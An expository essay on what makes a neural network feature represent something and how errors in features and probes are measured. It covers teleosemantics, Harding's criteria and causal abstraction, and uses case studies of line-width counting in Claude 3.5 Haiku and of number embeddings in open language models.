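Teleosemantics derives the content of a state from its function. Ruth Millikan explains functions by selection. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped ancestral animals survive, whereas the thumping noise did not. A heart that stops pumping is still a heart, but it is malfunctioning. Dretske later argued that learning can also give a state a function, when the state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) summarises the theory as requiring both the right history of selection and the right use downstream. Under this theory, a state that represents horses still represents them when it fires at a cow, so the firing is a malfunction.

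Teleosemantics seems even better suited to networks than to animals, because developers know the training objective and can keep the data, whereas nobody can observe the ancestors of an animal that recognises horses. If training strengthened a feature because its response to horses reduced the loss, horses are its target, even if it often fires at other things. In the dialogue, the alignment researcher concludes that we have to find out both what an activation does and what it has been optimised for, though he doubts that teleosemantics is ultimately the right theory.

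A commenter objects that the training history may not cover the disputed case. If training included no cows at night, it did not select against firing at them, and a detector of "horse or cow at night" would have achieved the same loss as a detector of horses. A similar problem arises in biology with frogs, which snap at flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describe a rival hypothesis that selection favoured the frog's eye for locating black dots, which happened to be how the frog got flies.

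The commenter proposes using future selection to identify errors instead. The response was an error if the animal dies because it took a cow for a horse, or if the response disappears after a friend points out the horns. A deployed network with fixed weights undergoes no such selection. A researcher could still present the cow seen at night with its correct label and calculate whether a training step would lower the feature's activation. But someone has to choose the label "cow" over "horse or cow at night", and the theory was supposed to determine that choice.

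Another objection is that training acts on the network as a whole. Suppose one unit fires at horses and night cows, a second fires at horses and submarines, and a later layer responds only when both are active. That layer detects horses without error. Each unit has false alarms if its target is "horse", yet correcting them would not make the layer more accurate. A defender can reply that evolution also selects whole animals, and hearts still have functions. Training does compute a separate adjustment for each weight, but that adjustment depends on all the other weights. The first unit may have been selected for ruling out submarines, which nobody would guess from the pictures that activate it.

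A third difficulty is that some systems have no history of selection. For instance, someone could write a network's weights by hand or, in principle, get a working set by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes the philosopher Nicholas Shea's reply that such a system can acquire contents once it starts to interact with its environment and learn from feedback. On that view, two networks with identical weights can differ in whether they are making a mistake. Modern language models have the opposite problem of too much history. Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that they are trained in several stages with different objectives, so their history may not single out one target.

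### What the network does with the feature

Another commenter rejects the appeal to purpose, because people can be wrong about whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet even if the difference never mattered to their ancestors' survival. On this commenter's view, firing at the cow is a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions. Someone who takes the animal for a horse expects to see a horse when a flashlight comes on. If the person instead expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" accurately describes the state.

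A researcher can test this in a network that removes noise from pictures. If the feature fires and the network turns the dark shape into a clear horse, its later layers are treating the input as a horse. If the network produces horses and cows about equally often, those layers are treating the input as either animal. The researcher can also activate the feature artificially and see what the network draws. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this kind of intervention as a common way of interpreting units and activation vectors.

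The prediction view also explains what goes wrong for the prism-wearer, whose visual state leads to a reach in the wrong direction. Baker and colleagues suggest that in such cases the state may be sound but misused. The visual system still has usable information about the object, but the link to the arm no longer turns that information into a correct reach. A feature's value U therefore depends partly on how later layers use it.

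But later layers may use the same feature for different purposes. One may use it to draw a mane, while another uses it only to decide whether the picture contains a large animal. Firing at a cow is then an error for the first layer but not for the second. And if later layers correct the error, it doesn't count as a mistake under the prediction view.

Language models create a further problem because they predict text. If a document claims that the Earth is flat, a model predicts well by continuing as if that were true. In the dialogue, the philosopher doubts that such a model misrepresents anything by its own standards. He compares it to a false statement in Wikipedia, which he says is false only because of how people read it. Good prediction may therefore not settle whether a feature tracks truth or something that correlates with it, a problem discussed further in a later section.

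### A near match, or only a label

A looser view requires only an approximate correlation. The feature represents horses because it fires at things close to horses, and a cow at night looks enough like one. Most of our own ideas are partly wrong in this way. One commenter notes that a person in 1970 could correctly identify a campfire while believing that fire releases phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. But if the errors are large enough, we conclude that the idea is about something else. If a child says that Santa lives in the desert and has a venomous stinger, we conclude that the child is talking about a scorpion.

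The commenter who proposes this view admits that "close" is hard to define, because it is unclear which dimensions the distance should use. A cow at night is close to a horse in its pixels but not in its anatomy. If the margin is large enough, the disjunction also returns, since "anything within this distance of a horse" describes the feature without error. A match can also be a coincidence. A novel that happens to describe a real murder exactly is not about that murder. The commenter who raises this example requires that an optimisation process caused the match, which again raises the question of what the process was optimising for.

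Finally, one can say that the target is only the interpreter's label. In the thread, a defender of this view argues that no semantics is uniquely right and that labels are meant to cover the model's behaviour. Another commenter blames the apparent error on a poor choice of labels, arguing that the feature would have matched "looks like a horse" perfectly if the list had included it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) take a related position on how to divide a network into parts. They doubt that there is a single true division, and would judge each one by how well it helps us understand the network, predict its behaviour and intervene on it.

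That standard makes some labels better than others. "Looks like a horse" fits every firing, but unless someone defines it independently of the feature, it means only "activates this feature" and gives us nothing to test. From the label "horse", we can predict that activating the feature will add a mane to the picture, and that prediction can fail. Interpreters can choose the label, but their choice doesn't change what the network will do, so this view works best combined with tests of use.

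### Harding's criteria

Harding sets out such tests. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get Z wrong for some input.

To test for information, a researcher fits a probe and checks it on new inputs. The mutual information between the property and the activations h is

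I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is what remains once h is known. The probe's average loss is never lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees that the information is there. It doesn't show that the network uses it.

Testing whether the network uses its information about Z requires an intervention. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode Z, so Harding substitutes a set of probes for them, such as linear probes no larger than necessary. The researcher changes the activations so that all these probes predict Z with less certainty, while the predictions of probes for other properties stay nearly the same. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information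 about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. A change from "is" to "was" would suggest that the intervention had disturbed something else.

To test for misrepresentation, a researcher moves the activations towards the true value of Z. If the output improves in the expected way, the original activations misrepresented Z. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can change the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

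For the dark cow, the test changes the activations until the probes return "no horse", without changing what other probes return about the lighting or the number of legs. If the network now draws a cow, the feature had misrepresented the picture. Correcting an error would not explain this result if the target were "horse or cow at night", because the feature already had the right value for that target.

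This is good evidence for "horse", but the test still needs a standard for what counts as a better output. Harding supplies one by specifying the task in advance. If the task were to draw any large animal, replacing the horse with a cow would be no improvement. She says that her notion of representation is relative to the task, and that the criteria are not a complete theory of content. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* similarly treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a condition a good theory must satisfy, rather than as what determines what a state represents. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) nonetheless uses all three criteria to define a representation.

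The interventions are also hard to carry out. A common shortcut is to copy in the activations from another picture, say of a cow in daylight. This works only if the network represents that second picture correctly, which the researcher must establish separately. Another method repeatedly fits a linear probe and deletes the information the probe uses, but a non-linear probe may still recover the property, and the deletion can damage information about other properties. If no intervention can change "horse" without also changing "horse-shaped", Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

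### A variable with the wrong value

Causal abstraction compares the network with a complete algorithm instead of testing one property at a time. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches, then checks whether B₁ equals B₂.

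A network implements the algorithm if interventions on the two have corresponding effects:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network and H is the algorithm. The function τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω matches each intervention i on the network with one on the algorithm. If the researcher sets the part of the network that corresponds to B₂ to "different", the network's answer should change as the algorithm's would if B₂ were set to "different".

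A variable misrepresents its input when its value differs from the one the algorithm would give it. If both faces in the second pair are smiling but B₂ has the value "different", B₂ is wrong, and the final answer will be wrong too if B₁ is right. Likewise, a trained network may follow the algorithm on almost every input but enter its "same" state for one pair of different objects. It seems natural to call that an error.

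However, Geiger and colleagues point out that a second algorithm can include the exception. Its version of B₂ returns "same" for identical pairs and also for that one odd pair, so the network implements this algorithm without error. This is the disjunction problem again, applied to whole algorithms. They conclude that misrepresentation is possible only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate algorithm as the explanation. We might prefer it because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the deviation as an error and tends to correct it.

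Even an exact fit would be weak evidence that an algorithm explains a network. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that if the translation τ can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that solves the task. Researchers therefore usually restrict τ, often to linear functions. Geiger and colleagues add that a good explanation should predict what the network does with new inputs.

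A researcher could test the horse feature on cows in fog, deer at dusk and cows at night under a bright lamp. If the feature fires at the foggy cow and the deer but not at the brightly lit cow, "horse, with errors in poor visibility" predicts the results better than "horse or cow at night". But "horse-shaped outline" may predict the same results without counting any of them as errors. New inputs can rule out a list of special cases, but they may not show whether the feature represents an object or the appearance that the network uses to recognise it.

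### When the best detector is biased

Even when its target is agreed, a feature can make errors without working badly. Baker and colleagues mention a creature whose sense of nearby predators is biased toward false alarms. This bias can protect the creature, since ignoring a predator can be fatal and running from a harmless animal does little harm.

Suppose the creature gets one of three signals on each of 1,000 occasions:

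| Signal | Predator | No predator | Chance of a predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Faint | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| None | 10 | 700 | 1.4% |

A strict detector fires only at clear signals. It misses 40 predators and gives 10 false alarms, so it is wrong 5% of the time. A lenient detector also fires at faint signals. It misses 10 predators and gives 200 false alarms, so it is wrong 21% of the time. If a miss does 20 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the strict detector's errors do 20 · 40 + 10 = 810 units of harm, and the lenient one's do 20 · 10 + 200 = 400. Always firing would give 900 false alarms, which do 900 units of harm.

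In general, the detector should fire when the expected cost of silence exceeds that of an alarm. If p is the chance of a predator, this means

p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

which is 1/21, or about 4.8%, in the example. With equal costs the threshold would be 50%, and the strict detector would be best.

The lenient detector has a bias of +0.22 (200/900) when there is no predator and −0.10 when there is one. Harding's test would count each false alarm as a misrepresentation, because correcting it saves the creature a needless run. But the detector cannot remove those false alarms by itself, since a faint signal is the same whether or not a predator is there. An engineer who made the detector stricter to reduce its error rate would double the harm to the creature.

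The rest of the system determines whether it is better to call the lenient detector error-free by changing its target to "a chance of a predator above 4.8%". The creature might instead have an unbiased internal estimate of 86%, 14% or 1.4%, and a later stage that triggers flight above 4.8%. Its behaviour would be the same, but the bias would no longer be in the feature. A commenter in the thread suggests training small networks on noisy signals with rewards that favour one kind of error and then examining their intermediate detectors, which could show where training puts the bias.

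### What to state with an error figure

An analyst who reports an error for the horse feature should therefore state:

- **The target and the reason for choosing it.** The definition must settle whether a cow at night counts. The reason may be the training objective, the later use of the feature or simply the analyst's interest. If a rival target fits equally well, its error figure belongs in the report too.
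- **The location and the scale.** This means the layer, the direction or unit, and the scale map or cut-off, along with any evidence that later layers use the feature in the same way.
- **The inputs.** The specificity of 97.8% holds for a collection with 20 night cows among 900 pictures without horses. If 400 of the 900 showed night cows, it would be 55.6%.
- **The task and the costs, if the analyst calls the error a malfunction.** Without them, a false alarm shows only that the feature differs from the target.

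For the invented pictures, a complete statement might be: "We chose 'horse' as the target because the network draws a horse whenever this unit is active. For that target, the unit has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 97.8% at a cut-off of 0.5. All its false alarms are cows at night, which make up 2% of the pictures. We have not ruled out 'horse-shaped outline' as the target."

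## How a language model counts characters, and where it miscounts

Emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width, and a language model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, does this. The task is harder for a model than for a person because the model receives tokens instead of characters. Tokens are words or pieces of words, each encoded as an ID number, and the number for "aluminum" doesn't indicate that the word has eight letters.

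One test text has an implied line width of 50 characters, and its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 so far. The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten more, including the space and the full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. Both predictions depend on the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of the next word.

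The target T is the number of characters since the last line break, including the current token. Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones for widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. A few lines of code then give the exact value of T at every token, whereas for most internal features researchers usually need human labels for the target or have to argue about what it is. Researchers can also change T by editing the text.

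### From token lengths to a running count

The counting relies on attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head divides a total weight of 1, called attention, among the tokens and outputs the weighted average of what they contribute. An average does not normally grow as a line gets longer, so it is not obvious how a head could count.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple model of how it could. Suppose the head gives a small weight α to each token since the last line break and all the remaining weight to the line break itself, which contributes nothing. If each token contributes its length ℓ, the output after j tokens is

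α · ℓ₁ + α · ℓ₂ + … + α · ℓⱼ = α · T

With α = 0.05, this works for 20 tokens. After that, the weight on the line break is zero and can't fall further, so the output stops growing.

The real heads are cruder, and several of them contribute to the count. In an archival version of the paper, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) describe one head in the first layer. For about four tokens after a line break, it puts all its attention on the break, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20. It then spreads its attention over the preceding tokens. Once the break gets no attention, the head defaults to a count of about 40, roughly eight tokens of five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads do the same from different starting points.

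Together, five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, accounting for 93% of the variance in the true counts. 11 heads across both layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads use the first layer's estimate as well as the token lengths.

This method could bias the count. Suppose a line has eight tokens that average three characters. The true count is 24, but the head's default is 40, an error of +16 before the correction for short tokens. If the corrections are too small overall, the count will be too high in lines of short tokens and too low in lines of long ones. A researcher could test this by comparing lines with the same number of characters but different numbers of tokens.

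### A curve instead of a number line

To see how the model stores the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold because a single number gives the position along it, even though it bends through several dimensions.

Using a method similar to a sparse autoencoder, they also found ten features, each of which responds to one stretch of the curve. For example, one is active for counts of about 35 to 55, and another for 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The features resemble place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

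Storing 150 counts along a line that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while the activations stay about the same size. On a straight line, either the activations for high counts would have to be very large, or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish given the noise. Giving each count its own dimension would use too much of the network's capacity.

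The scale map therefore cannot be a straight-line formula. One choice that Gurnee and colleagues describe is to project the activations into the six dimensions and take the nearest point on the curve:

U = the count c whose average μ_c is closest to the projected activation

The length of the projection then indicates how confident the estimate is. Like a least-squares line, this scale map absorbs offsets and gains, but it also absorbs almost any other distortion that depends only on the count, because the true counts define every point on the curve. The errors that remain visible are scatter and differences between texts with the same true count.

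### From the count to the line break

The model represents the line width separately, at the line breaks. Each line-break token carries a count of the characters in the line that just ended. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current count.

How strongly a head attends to an earlier token depends on how well that token's activations match the current token's after both are transformed. The transformation in a boundary head rotates one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. With an offset of 5, for instance, a count of 45 would match a width of 50. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the line is nearly full. The rotation raises the highest cosine similarity between the count and width directions from about 0.25 to close to 1, where 1 means identical directions.

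The model uses several boundary heads with different offsets, because a single head's output may be about the same with 5 characters left in the line as with 17. The sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the possible numbers of characters left near the end of a line.

Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text. It ranked a place where the line should break above one where it should not 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91). The failures include cases where the model predicted the wrong next word.

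An offset in the count affects this comparison unless the width has the same offset. For example, if only the count is 2 too low, the model overestimates the space left on the line by two characters. The heads that measure the width are partly different from those that count the current line, so their errors may not cancel.

### How precise the count is

A linear probe fitted after the second layer (layer 1 in Gurnee and colleagues' numbering) predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. They also trained a probe that treats the 150 counts as separate categories, which has a root mean square error of 5 characters. The two results are consistent, because an R² of 0.985 corresponds to an error of about 5.3 characters when counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150.

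Gurnee and colleagues take the error of 5 as a sign of noise in the representation itself. That figure is the total error M − T, which also includes any fault in the probe. But the sparse features, found by a different method, also respond to wide ranges of counts, which supports the noise interpretation.

The model's count becomes less precise as it rises. Features for higher counts respond to wider ranges, as do the probes, so the model distinguishes 20 from 25 more sharply than 120 from 125. Humans and other animals also perceive larger numbers less precisely. A single error figure of 5 characters therefore averages the more precise counts on short lines with the less precise counts on long ones.

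The bends in the curve can also cause occasional large errors. As the difference between two counts grows, the similarity between their directions falls below zero and then rises again, a pattern called ringing. A noisy activation may therefore resemble a distant count more than one at a moderate distance. The model's attention heads mostly avoid these errors because they give much more weight to the best match than to weaker ones.

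The error also depends on the layer. The representation becomes sharper over the first four layers, so a probe on an early layer may overstate the error in the count that later parts of the model use.

The choice of what to probe for also mattered. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first studied the task with probes and interventions alone. They later concluded that they had been probing for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. Some of the count features also respond to more than the count. Of three that respond to counts of about 20 to 45, one responds more strongly on wide lines and another responds more strongly near the end of a line. Estimating the count from either of these two would add an error that depends on the line width.

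### Changing the count inside the model

To check that the model uses this representation, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the count subspace from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break but changed little elsewhere. They compared this with deleting a random subspace of the same size.

They then changed the count in the aluminum text without changing the text. At the end of the line, where the true count is 42, they subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for another count c:

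new activation = old activation − μ_original + μ_c

The intervention covered three adjacent early layers and the last two tokens, keeping the two counts six characters apart. Since "aluminum." needs ten characters and the limit is 50, a count of 40 or less should leave room for the word. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace changed whether the model broke the line. A similar intervention on the characters remaining also changed the prediction.

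These experiments show that the later layers use the position on the curve as a count. They don't show that the count is accurate on any particular line, because the researchers used true counts to label the averages they inserted.

### A marker that restarts the count

Gurnee and colleagues next looked for inputs that would make the counting fail. They examined the counting heads on other kinds of text and found that some behaved differently in git diffs, which record the changes between two versions of a file. In these files, "@@" marks off information about line numbers. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to the "@@" instead. This may be useful in a diff, where the text to be counted can begin after the marker.

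They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum text, keeping the line length the same. The heads now attended to the "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the new line correctly. Gurnee and colleagues call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

Any odd characters might disturb a prediction, so they also tried 180 different pairs in the same positions. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few pairs had a much larger effect, including "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||", most of which occur in code or as separators. Pairs that drew more attention away from the usual place also tended to change the prediction more. The moderate effect of ordinary pairs suggests that some of the disturbance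 is unrelated to where counting starts.

A constructed example shows what a complete restart would do to the count. Suppose a line has 60 characters and the counting starts again after the first 25. The feature's value is then 35, and the feature error is −25. If the marker comes z characters into the line, the bias function is

b(t, z) = −z

for every true count t beyond the marker. Moving the marker five characters to the right should lower the count by five.

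Noise behaves differently. Suppose the count also has a standard deviation of 5 characters, and 2% of the lines have a marker after 25 characters:

| Lines of 60 characters | Average count | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | 60 | 0 | 5 |
| Marker after 25 characters | 35 | −25 | 5 |
| All lines together | 59.5 | −0.5 | 6.1 |

A researcher who pools all the lines will find almost no bias and slightly more noise. Wider features at high counts increase the standard deviation of the error but, unlike the marker, need not change its average.

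The experiments on Haiku measured attention and output probabilities, so they don't establish that the count itself fell by z. The heads attended to the previous line break as well as to the marker, so the restart may have been partial. A mixture of the activations for 60 and 35 might not lie on the curve, in which case the count would become less certain as well as lower.

It is also unclear which quantity the model got wrong. The model measures the width of a finished line by attending from one line break to the previous one, so the marker could have made it underestimate the line width instead of the current count. The model could have failed to break the line because an underestimated count left too much apparent room, or because an underestimated width put the count beyond the limit, where the boundary heads may not respond. Probes for both quantities would show which happened.

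A version in which the model has to choose the shorter of two texts gives better evidence for a restart. Inserting "@@" changed the model's answer, regardless of the order of the options. But when the part after the marker was longer than the other text, the model correctly chose the other text. It behaved as if the marked text began at the marker.

The feature is wrong in ordinary prose even if we describe it as tracking "characters since the last place where counting should start". Under that description it is right about diffs, but in prose counting should start at the line break. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model has misapplied something it learned from diffs.

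The researchers found the mechanism before the error, unlike in the pulse oximeter case. They used the attention pattern in diffs to predict a failure in ordinary prose, and then produced that failure. They did not predict its size, whereas an engineer can calculate how much error a thermometer's cable will add.

### The same count in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, but other models also count characters. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study on models with public weights, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of the line breaks correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. T-Tech suggests that the difference comes from the training data, since size cannot explain it. Probes also recovered the count less well from GPT-2 (R² of at most 0.36) than from Gemma-2-9B (0.87).

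*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes a related circuit in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compares the current position with a goal length. The model uses it for other tasks, such as writing a sentence of a fixed length. The circuit's geometry matches that of the line-breaking circuit.

In several of the models that T-Tech studied, the count curve looks like a helix that makes one turn about every 155 characters. T-Tech points out that this is close to the 150-character width of the test lines. The period may therefore reflect the range of counts in the test more than a fixed property of the models. In later work on Llama-3.1-8B, extending the range to 300 characters did not produce a second turn in the activations, which supports this explanation.

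### Training the curve directly

In that later work, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked whether improving the curve's shape would improve line breaking. They first confirmed that Llama-3.1-8B uses its character count to break lines. Three dimensions at layer 5 contain most of the curve, and deleting them raised the average line-breaking error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters in text 150 characters wide. Deleting three random dimensions had no effect.

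Todd and colleagues also fitted probes for the count and for its position around the helix. Deleting the three directions these probes read had little effect at widths up to 150, although the error grew at larger widths. A probe can therefore read the count from directions that the model hardly needs.

They then trained the model in two ways. Both used a small set of additional weights in the first six layers and the same texts, with widths up to 150. Ordinary fine-tuning rewarded correct predictions of the next token. Geometry training ignored the model's predictions and pulled its activations towards an ideal helix, by minimising

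L = L_mean + λ · L_spread

L_mean = the average over all counts v of ‖μ̂_v − μ_v‖² / r₀²

L_spread = (σ / σ₀ − τ)²

Here μ̂_v is the model's average activation for count v, μ_v is the intended position of that average on the helix, and r₀ measures how widely the original averages were spread. The scatter of activations around their averages is σ, and its original value is σ₀. Since τ was 0.5, the second term was meant to halve the scatter. The first term resembles a correction for bias and the second a reduction in noise, although both act on distances between activations rather than on errors in characters.

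| Version of the model | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) | Average line-breaking error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 characters |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 0.73 | 4.6 characters |
| After geometry training | 0.93 | 7.3 characters |

The errors are averages over widths up to 300 characters and different numbers of preceding lines. Geometry training almost halved the error without rewarding correct line breaks. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it more but hardly changed the helix. A curve closer to the ideal shape therefore does not necessarily mean a more accurate count, and the R² in the table cannot be used to measure feature error.

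Todd and colleagues also tested how much the helix contributes by copying only its three coordinates from a trained model into the original. The error fell from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, whichever trained model they used. Copying all the activations at layer 5 from the geometry-trained model reduced it to 7.3. Most of the benefit must therefore come from other changes caused by the training.

Other training targets support the same conclusion. Training a probe's reading to equal the true count, with no helix, gave an error of 7.9 characters. Imposing the helix on three random dimensions achieved nearly half of the full improvement, with an error of 10.6. Leaving out the term for scatter raised the error only from 7.3 to 7.8. The copying experiment shows that the training did more than move the averages, so these results don't establish that the original errors were mostly bias.

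The line-breaking error is also an indirect measure of the count. The original model's error was 32.9 characters when it had seen only one to three complete lines, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 6.8. With so few examples, the model may be uncertain about the line width even if its count is right. The test also detects only breaks that come too early, because the lines in the test texts never exceed the limit. A count that is too high can cause an early break, but the test would mostly miss a count that is too low, as after a restart at "@@".

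Geometry training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 52.5% to 49.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning left both scores almost unchanged.

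## Numbers in language models and the errors of the probes that read them

When a language model processes the question "What is the sum of 583 and 214?", it first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of activations learned for that token during training. In several recent models, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token with its own embedding. The target quantity is the number's value, which is printed in the text. If a probe returns 571 for the token "583", either the embedding carries the wrong value or the probe has misread it.

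### Rough readings from early probes

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) fitted linear probes to two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B as they processed addition questions. Because the numbers ranged from 2 to 10 digits, the probes predicted their logarithms. The predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms at every layer, but fewer than half came within 1% of the true number.

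A strong correlation is easy to achieve with this data set because it had equally many examples of each length, measured in digits. If the numbers within each length were evenly spread, a probe that detected only the number of digits would explain 99% of the variance in the logarithms. In the first layer of the smaller LLaMA-2 model, the probe's readings fell into bands that followed the number of digits.

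Zhu and colleagues suggested that the models might use a non-linear code or might encode numbers imprecisely. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer of 256 units, did no better than the linear one, so they concluded that the encoding was linear or nearly so. That left imprecision as the natural explanation, and other researchers reached the same conclusion. Imprecise encoding could also explain why language models make mistakes in arithmetic.

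### A straight line through a circle

A small example shows how an exact feature can produce rough readings. Suppose a network stores a digit n from 0 to 9 as one of ten equally spaced positions on a circle, using two activations, cos(36° · n) and sin(36° · n). Every digit has its own position, so the feature error is zero. The best straight-line probe, fitted by least squares to all ten digits, is

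M = 4.5 − cos(36° · n) − 3.08 · sin(36° · n)

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Error | +3.5 | +0.9 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.9 | −3.5 |

The probe gives the same output for 0 and 4, and for 1 and 3, because a linear function has the same value at two points on the circle. It explains 63% of the variance in the digits, with a root mean square error of 1.7. Someone who saw only those two figures would probably conclude that the network represents digits roughly. The individual errors also look like compression toward the middle of the range, since the probe's estimate is much too high for 0 and much too low for 9.

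A second probe, which compares the two activations with the ten known positions and returns the nearest digit, makes no errors. The activations are the same in both tests, so the first probe's errors must have been reading errors. If the second probe had also failed, the source of the errors would have remained unknown, because a probe of another form might still have succeeded.

### A probe built for waves

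*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) ran this kind of test on Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found that parts of a number's embedding rise and fall in sine waves as the number increases from 0 to 999. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers carries information about the last digit, and one that repeats every 2 separates odd from even. Longer waves indicate the number's approximate size.

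They compared four probes. One was a straight line, and another was the exponential of a straight line, which suits a logarithmic code. The other two choose among the 1,000 possible numbers by giving each a score:

score(i) = (W_out · sᵢ) · (W_in · x)

Here x is the embedding and sᵢ is a fixed description of the number i. In the sinusoidal probe, sᵢ lists the values of many sine and cosine waves at i, while in the binary probe it lists the binary digits of i. Training sets the weights W_in and W_out, and the probe's reading is the number with the highest score.

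Each model has only one embedding for each number, so a probe could memorise them all. To prevent this, Kadlčík and colleagues divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with a probe fitted to the other 19. A reading counted as correct only if it was exactly right. The sinusoidal probe consistently did best, with near-perfect accuracy on almost every model. In Llama 3 1B, for instance, it failed on only four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999), an accuracy of 99.6%.

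The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern and which the sinusoidal probe read poorly. Yet this model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than any of the smaller OLMo 2 models. It must have access to accurate values to add this well, so the probe probably caused the poor readings.

A probe may be unable to read a number from a wave even when the wave is visible. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that many kinds of language model, and even older word embeddings, have waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A linear classifier needs these waves to recover a number's remainder after division by the period, but only some of the models and embeddings arrange the numbers so that it can.

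### Does the probe work out the answer itself?

The sinusoidal probe has many adjustable weights, so it could compute the number itself instead of reading it from the embedding. Kadlčík and colleagues checked this by replacing the embeddings with random vectors and, separately, by shuffling them among the numbers. Accuracy fell to zero in both cases. (Shuffling is a form of control task, discussed in a later section.) The probe also had to identify numbers absent from its training data, which it could not have done from a memorised list. The binary probe has a similar design but did worse, so flexibility alone does not explain the sinusoidal probe's accuracy.

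These checks show that the embeddings contain the information, but the objection is still partly right. The probe does a real calculation when it combines several waves into one number, and the network may never do the same. It could add the last digits using the wave of period 10 and estimate the size of the sum separately, without ever forming the value 583. The 99.6% accuracy therefore measures how well the embedding identifies the number, which is not quite the same as the accuracy of a single internal value that later layers use.

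The same doubt arises when a probe reads the result of a comparison, because a linear classifier could make the comparison itself by subtracting one number's stored logarithm from the other's. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered 50% to 70% correctly, while linear classifiers fitted to their activations were right 94% to 99% of the time. In four of the models, the classifiers did much better on close pairs than a probe that estimated the ratio of the two numbers. Yuchi and colleagues infer that those models do compare the numbers internally and then fail to express the result.

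### Errors that remain in the embeddings

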